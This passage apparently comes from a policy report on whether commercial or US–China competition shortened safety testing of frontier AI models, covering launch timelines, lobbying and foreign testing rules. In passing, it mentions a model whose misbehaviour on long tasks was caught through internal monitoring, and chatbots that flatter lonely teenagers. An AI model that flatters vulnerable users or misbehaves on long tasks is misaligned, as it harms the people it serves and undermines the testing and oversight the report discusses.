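The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside companies, where they could test checkpoints during training and see how staff use the model. They would then depend less on having time to test just before launch. The bill's liability rule would also raise L for every developer, giving companies more reason to test even when no official was checking. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and developers release several models in that time.

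Companies disagree about how far Congress should go. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory testing, independent evaluation and giving the government power to block high-risk models. OpenAI wants a single national standard to replace state laws, but none of the three bills would provide one.

Anna Wang has proposed a fixed waiting period before a developer starts using a new model internally, which would cover a gap in Order 14409. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it and gave it to partners. Even if the government had received access a full 30 days before that release, staff would already have been using the model for at least 12 days.

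A fixed period also has an advantage over a maximum. If every company has to wait equally long, none can launch earlier by testing less. Developers would still need to use the time well, since waiting alone wouldn't improve their understanding of the model. Some problems also appear only in use. OpenAI discovered the misbehaviour of its model for long tasks by monitoring it while staff worked with it, and a waiting period would have delayed that discovery unless testers had imitated the same work.

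A required wait before internal use would be harder to enforce than a delay before release, because outsiders can see when a product goes on sale but not when an engineer first uses a new checkpoint. It would also burden developers more, because they use their newest models to write code and do research, and a month without one slows work on the next. The objection about China is stronger here than it was against the 90-day draft, because the wait would delay the development of American AI as well as its sale.

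## How much of the pressure is commercial and how much is national

Trump cited the US lead over China when he cancelled the 90-day draft, so the idea of a national race has affected at least one rule about testing. It is much harder to show that the idea has affected a company's choice of launch date. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are in both, so either race could explain a hurried launch.

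Commercial pressure comes from a developer's fear of losing customers, investors or staff to another company. National pressure comes from a government that wants its country to stay ahead, or from company leaders who believe it must. The table compares ten launches with rival launches from around the same time.

| Developer and model | Release date | Reported testing time | Kind of source | Rival launch close by | Evidence that national competition influenced the date |
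|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | One week for catastrophic-risk tests | Anonymous insiders; an anonymous OpenAI representative confirmed the week | Google's annual event, a day later | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | About a week (METR) | Evaluator's report | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three days earlier | None |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Unknown; model card 22 days late | Company document, outside critics | OpenAI's image generator, same day | None |
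| OpenAI, o3 | 16 April 2025 | "Days" for some testers; 15 days for METR | Eight mostly anonymous people; system card | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 days earlier | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | About a week for outside evaluators | Research paper | Google's annual event, two days earlier | None |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Unknown; no model card until August | Staff of rival companies | GPT-5, four weeks later | None |
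| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Three weeks (METR) | Evaluator's report, system card | Claude Opus 4.1, two days earlier | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | About a week for outside evaluators | Research paper | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, same day | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 (preview 26 June) | 36 days for private testing companies | System card | Claude Fable 5, a month earlier | Yes, but a government request delayed it by 13 days |
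| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Unknown | Company documents | Claude Fable 5.1, two days earlier | None; OpenAI gave security reasons for its pauses |

There is no evidence that competition with China brought any of these launches forward. National policy clearly affected the timing in only one case, where it delayed the launch.

Companies seldom explain their launch dates, however, and close dates are weak evidence that one launch prompted another. So many companies release models that almost any launch falls close to another. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, released an updated model the day before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and an experimental one on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. There is no sign that Google or Anthropic was reacting to either release.

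### Whom the companies were chasing

Every rival named as the reason for a hurried launch has been American. Fortune (2024) called the GPT-4o launch "preemptive" because it came just before Google's event, and the plaintiffs suing OpenAI also link the launch to that event. In the Washington Post's article on the GPT-4o tests, reprinted in the Sun Journal, critics accuse OpenAI's leaders of putting commercial interests first, and the article doesn't mention China. One user guessed that o3 was OpenAI's response to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

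Some of the commercial pressure came from investors and had little to do with any one rival. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) describes OpenAI's change from a nonprofit laboratory into a product company that needed to attract and please investors. Such a company has a reason to keep to its launch dates even when no rival is about to release a model.

The pressure to shorten testing also depends on how far behind each rival is. If Google is three weeks behind OpenAI, OpenAI could lose its lead by testing for three more weeks. If a Chinese developer is six months behind, OpenAI would still be far ahead of it after the same delay. National competition could still make a government that counts every delay worry about those three weeks, but it gives a company much less reason to skip the testing.

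### Whether the shortening came before the policy

Neither Trump's repeal of Biden's reporting rules nor the AI Action Plan can have started the practice of shortening safety tests. OpenAI compressed its GPT-4o tests in May 2024, eight months before the repeal and more than a year before the plan. When William Saunders complained of rushed safety work, he was describing even earlier products.

National competition is older than Trump's policies, which supports those who blame it for the pressure. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022 Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters, who later wrote that every private conversation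 with Biden's senior officials about AI came back to China.

But Biden's main method was to slow China down with chip controls. In the formula for a developer's best testing time, a developer loses less from each week of delay when its rival is slower, so the controls should have given American companies more time to test. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument for racing in 2024, saying that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he assumed the government would want to use it that way, and they see little sign that Trump's administration does.

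The 2025 policies came too late to have caused the GPT-4o case, but the older belief in a race with China could have contributed, since it already existed when OpenAI set the date.

### Companies under the same government

In 2025 and 2026, all the leading American developers had the same president and heard the same speeches about China, but they handled releases differently. Google and xAI released leading models without safety reports, while Anthropic withheld its best model from general sale. OpenAI gave some testers only days to test o3, but later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

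National policy can't explain differences between companies that all faced it. Those differences must come from the companies or their models, such as how alarming the test results were or whether the company had another good model to sell in the meantime.

If talk of China shortened testing by three days at every American company, a comparison among those companies wouldn't show it. To detect the effect, a researcher would need a frontier developer in a country whose government didn't see itself as racing, and there isn't one. Nearly all frontier developers outside the United States are Chinese, and they disclose even less than American companies about how long they test for dangerous abilities.

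### What happened when policy changed

METR had slightly less time to evaluate GPT-4.5, OpenAI's first launch after the January 2025 repeal, but by GPT-5 it had about twice as long as before the repeal. If the repeal had loosened companies' testing, outside evaluators should have had less time.

The Financial Times' report on o3 does not show that the repeal made testing shorter and shallower. The report came three months after the repeal, but it compared o3 with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Testing could have shrunk from six months to days at any point in the two years between, and the GPT-4o case suggests that much of the reduction had happened by May 2024.

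The next big change, in June 2026, was towards more government involvement, and its clearest effect on testing time was the delay to GPT-5.6.

METR's figures are poor evidence that the repeal did no harm, because OpenAI decides how much access METR gets and METR was becoming better known throughout the period. But the figures don't support the claim that the repeal did harm, either.

### DeepSeek

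DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released on 20 January 2025, is the hardest case to classify as commercial or national pressure. The company is Chinese, and American politicians treated R1 as a warning to the United States. But R1 was also free to download and use, and within a week DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to respond wherever DeepSeek was based.

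A week after the release, Sam Altman wrote on X that he welcomed the new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward. This is the closest there is to direct evidence that a Chinese company affected an American launch schedule.

The launches that followed DeepSeek's R1 provide less evidence than one might expect that it shortened safety testing. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that outside safety testers had finished with the model and that it would ship in about two weeks. R1 therefore can't have cut that testing short. It is more likely to have affected GPT-4.5, which METR had for only about a week and which OpenAI launched 38 days after R1. But that launch also came three days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR had been given only a few days longer to test o1-preview, months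 before R1. OpenAI's o3 came out later still, 12 weeks after R1.

One way to separate the two causes is to imagine that a start-up in Texas had released R1 on the same terms. OpenAI would have faced the same loss of customers and had the same reason to hurry. But there would have been no political reaction like that of David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who said R1 showed that the president had been right to repeal Biden's order, which "hamstrung American AI companies".

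Sacks's remark also shows that the argument can be used to justify positions people already held. Transformer points out that Trump repealed the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can only have justified the decision afterwards. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* makes the same point about OpenAI and Meta, which both cited DeepSeek in support of policies they had been lobbying for before most people had heard of it.

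On this evidence, DeepSeek's effect on launch dates was probably commercial, and its effect on the argument over regulation was mostly national. The division isn't perfect, because an investor or a general might worry more about a Chinese rival than an equally skilled American one, and that worry could put pressure on a company through its funding or government contracts.

### The case that race rhetoric matters

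*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race was under way. Either the talk or an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict between countries more likely.

National rivalry could add to the danger by making people more afraid of a rival's success. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials might accept a large risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. In their model, Armstrong and colleagues use the term enmity for how bad a rival's success seems compared with a disaster. Some people think a success for the Chinese Communist Party would be as bad as a disaster, whereas OpenAI's leaders presumably don't think that about a success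 for Google. Higher enmity makes disaster more likely in the model, so national rivalry could be more dangerous than commercial rivalry even if it seldom determines when a company releases a model.

In a 2025 critique, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* makes a similar case. It accepts that there is a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, but describes the competitors as mostly American companies.

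China's own plans offer decent evidence for this. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, called AI+, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention general intelligence or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool its computing power for that purpose. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba do say they want to build general AI, but their companies have had far less money to spend than their American rivals.

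The claim that the United States and China are in an AI race can change behaviour even if it is false, and it may come true. A Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in 2025 complained that the first line of Trump's Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into one it has not yet joined. They add that a race makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

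These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the 2025 critique, co-wrote the 2018 paper and helped write the research behind the Transformer article. Rendall and colleagues rely on him for their account of China. He may well be right, but the four publications shouldn't count as four separate findings. None of them measures whether a developer that hears more talk about China tests its models for less time.

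### The China argument in lobbying

There is much better evidence that companies use the China argument than there is of how it affects testing. According to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The dispute then was about privacy, and companies later used the same argument against rules on testing.

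In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a state bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer calls the bill the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He said he objected to the bill because it singled out models by their size and cost, so the China argument may have made little difference.

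OpenAI made the argument in most detail in its 13 March 2025 submission to the White House, about a month before testers complained about o3. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It cited R1 as a sign of how close the competition was, while rating the model as at best equal to several American ones. It argued that state laws helped China because they are easier to enforce against companies in the United States than against those in China. It counted 781 state AI bills that year.

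OpenAI proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", including by testing models on secure government premises. It did not ask for shorter testing, but it proposed that the companies get liability protections in return, including an exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. It gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

The liability protections are the part of the submission that could affect testing. They would reduce a developer's own losses from a missed flaw, and in the earlier testing formula, halving those losses cuts the best testing time from 5.1 weeks to 3.6. OpenAI's proposal would probably have had a smaller effect, since a company would still have lost customers and faced other lawsuits after a disaster. Still, an argument about China could shorten tests in this way without anyone in government mentioning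 a launch date.

Fortune (2025) noted that Altman had moved far from his earlier position, having called for AI regulation many times over the years. Other companies took positions similar to OpenAI's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Google told the White House that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition", and that the big AI companies had thoroughly adopted the language of national security.

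Speakers have made opposite claims about China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, quotes a speaker who treated China as a country that regulates too much and warned against copying its AI rules. Opponents of SB 1047 argued that China would pull ahead while Americans regulated themselves. The speakers seem to have started from the conclusion that Congress or California should hold back, although both claims could be true if China is strict about some things and lax about others.

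By 2026 the argument had spread well beyond testing. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) described China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" used to argue against slowing down. WIRED had reported that a group backed by people in the technology industry was paying influencers to present China as a threat.

### Rhetoric as a result of commercial interest

This history suggests a simpler explanation, that companies want to release products quickly and with few rules, and talk about China because it helps them do so. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the industry, calls the idea of an arms race with China a critical asset for American AI companies. If this is the whole explanation, the companies would have tested their models for just as long even if nobody had mentioned China.

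The strongest support for this view is that companies draw whichever conclusion from the race suits their business. Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want the United States to win. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter export controls. Anthropic has also come to support mandatory testing, so believing in the race doesn't commit a company to testing less.

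The US government's behaviour only partly fits a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. An administration that thought a few weeks' lead might be decisive would be unlikely to do that.

National advantage is also a poor reason for an early public release. Critics of the race idea argued in a May 2026 Lawfare essay that AI knowledge is "leaky" because rivals quickly copy it and distil it, training their own models on the answers of a better one. A Chinese developer can start distilling an American model on the day it goes on sale. A government that cared only about its lead would want its companies to build the next model as fast as possible, use it privately and release it late, so the wish to sell a model early is commercial. When officials stepped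 in over GPT-5.6, they asked for a slower release, as this reasoning would predict.

Security officials also want tests, because they need to know what American models can do to American networks and how foreign models compare. CAISI's agreements serve both aims. But these officials focus on certain risks. Order 14409 covers only models with strong cyber abilities, and a security agency has no special reason to test whether a chatbot flatters lonely teenagers. National competition may therefore change what gets tested more than how long the tests last.

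The race argument can affect policy even if companies adopted it for commercial reasons. A researcher at the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Trump gave the race argument as his reason for cancelling the signing in May 2026, and companies would have little reason to use it if it persuaded nobody. Most plausibly, commercial interest sets the launch dates and supplies most of the rhetoric, which then helps keep governments from requiring a minimum amount of testing.

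### Testing rules in Europe, China and Britain

Other governments have dealt with testing time in ways that have little to do with who is ahead in AI. The European Union comes closest to giving a number. Companies that sign its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree to give evaluation teams, both internal and external, enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.

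The Code gives 20 days as an example rather than a legal minimum, so a company can argue that a particular test needed less. The Code doesn't require the 20 days to come just before release or to involve the final version. A company can also rely on earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and its light checks during training don't have to meet the standard.

A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially add to the risk, and the company must know of no other change that would make it more dangerous. Few frontier launches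 should qualify for the second exception, since developers advertise higher benchmark scores.

However, the reference model can be any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. OpenAI could therefore use o3 as the reference for a later model of similar ability, even though some of o3's testers had only a few days. It could hardly use a rival's closed model, because it would need full information about that model, including its parameters. The Code is stricter in this respect than OpenAI's own adjustment clause, which lets the company respond to a rival's model that it can examine only from outside.

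The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The duties it covers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would sign. Yet outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4, released before the duties applied, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released after. In that case, an indicative number without penalties seems to have made no difference to testing time. It is too early to tell whether the threat of fines will lead to longer testing.

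China controls releases more strictly. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests and lists 31 kinds of risk, from content that undermines the state or its official values to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Reviewers check a sample of answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable.

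These tests mainly check what a model says. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. They also apply only to public services, not to models that a company keeps for its own use. Even so, they count against the claim that American companies must hurry because Chinese ones face no checks. China's government wants to lead in AI and still makes developers wait for approval, because it fears political trouble more than a short delay. The US government began asking for delays when it became afraid of hacking.

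UK AISI has to persuade developers to let it test models before release, because it has no legal right to see them and no guaranteed number of days for testing. Most of the companies whose models it tests are American, and in September 2026 it faced the prospect of getting no new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A voluntary arrangement offers the least protection when a developer is in a hurry, whatever the reason.

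### What stands in the way of a firm answer

Ten launches is a small sample, and six of them were OpenAI's. The two best-known reports rely on anonymous sources who described what testing felt like from the inside but mostly couldn't have known why the company's leaders chose a release date. OpenAI's staff have also talked to journalists far more than Google's or xAI's have. This may mean OpenAI hurried more, or that its employees were unhappier or had more contacts in the press.

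No developer publishes how many days its own staff spend testing each model. The outside testing windows in the table are a poor substitute, and they vary too much to reveal a modest effect. METR's time with four OpenAI models, for example, ranged from 7 to 21 days. That range could easily hide the effects in the earlier illustration, where a national prize that raised the value of a release by 20% shortened testing by about three days, and a rival that doubled the cost of delay shortened it by about eight.

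Commercial and national pressure can also be hard to separate even with better records. David Sacks defined winning the AI race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". If a government measures national success by American companies' sales, a launch that wins customers serves both goals, and it makes little sense to ask which one made the company hurry.

Better evidence may emerge, at least for GPT-4o, because the plaintiffs can ask the courts to order OpenAI to hand over the messages in which Altman and his colleagues discussed the launch date.
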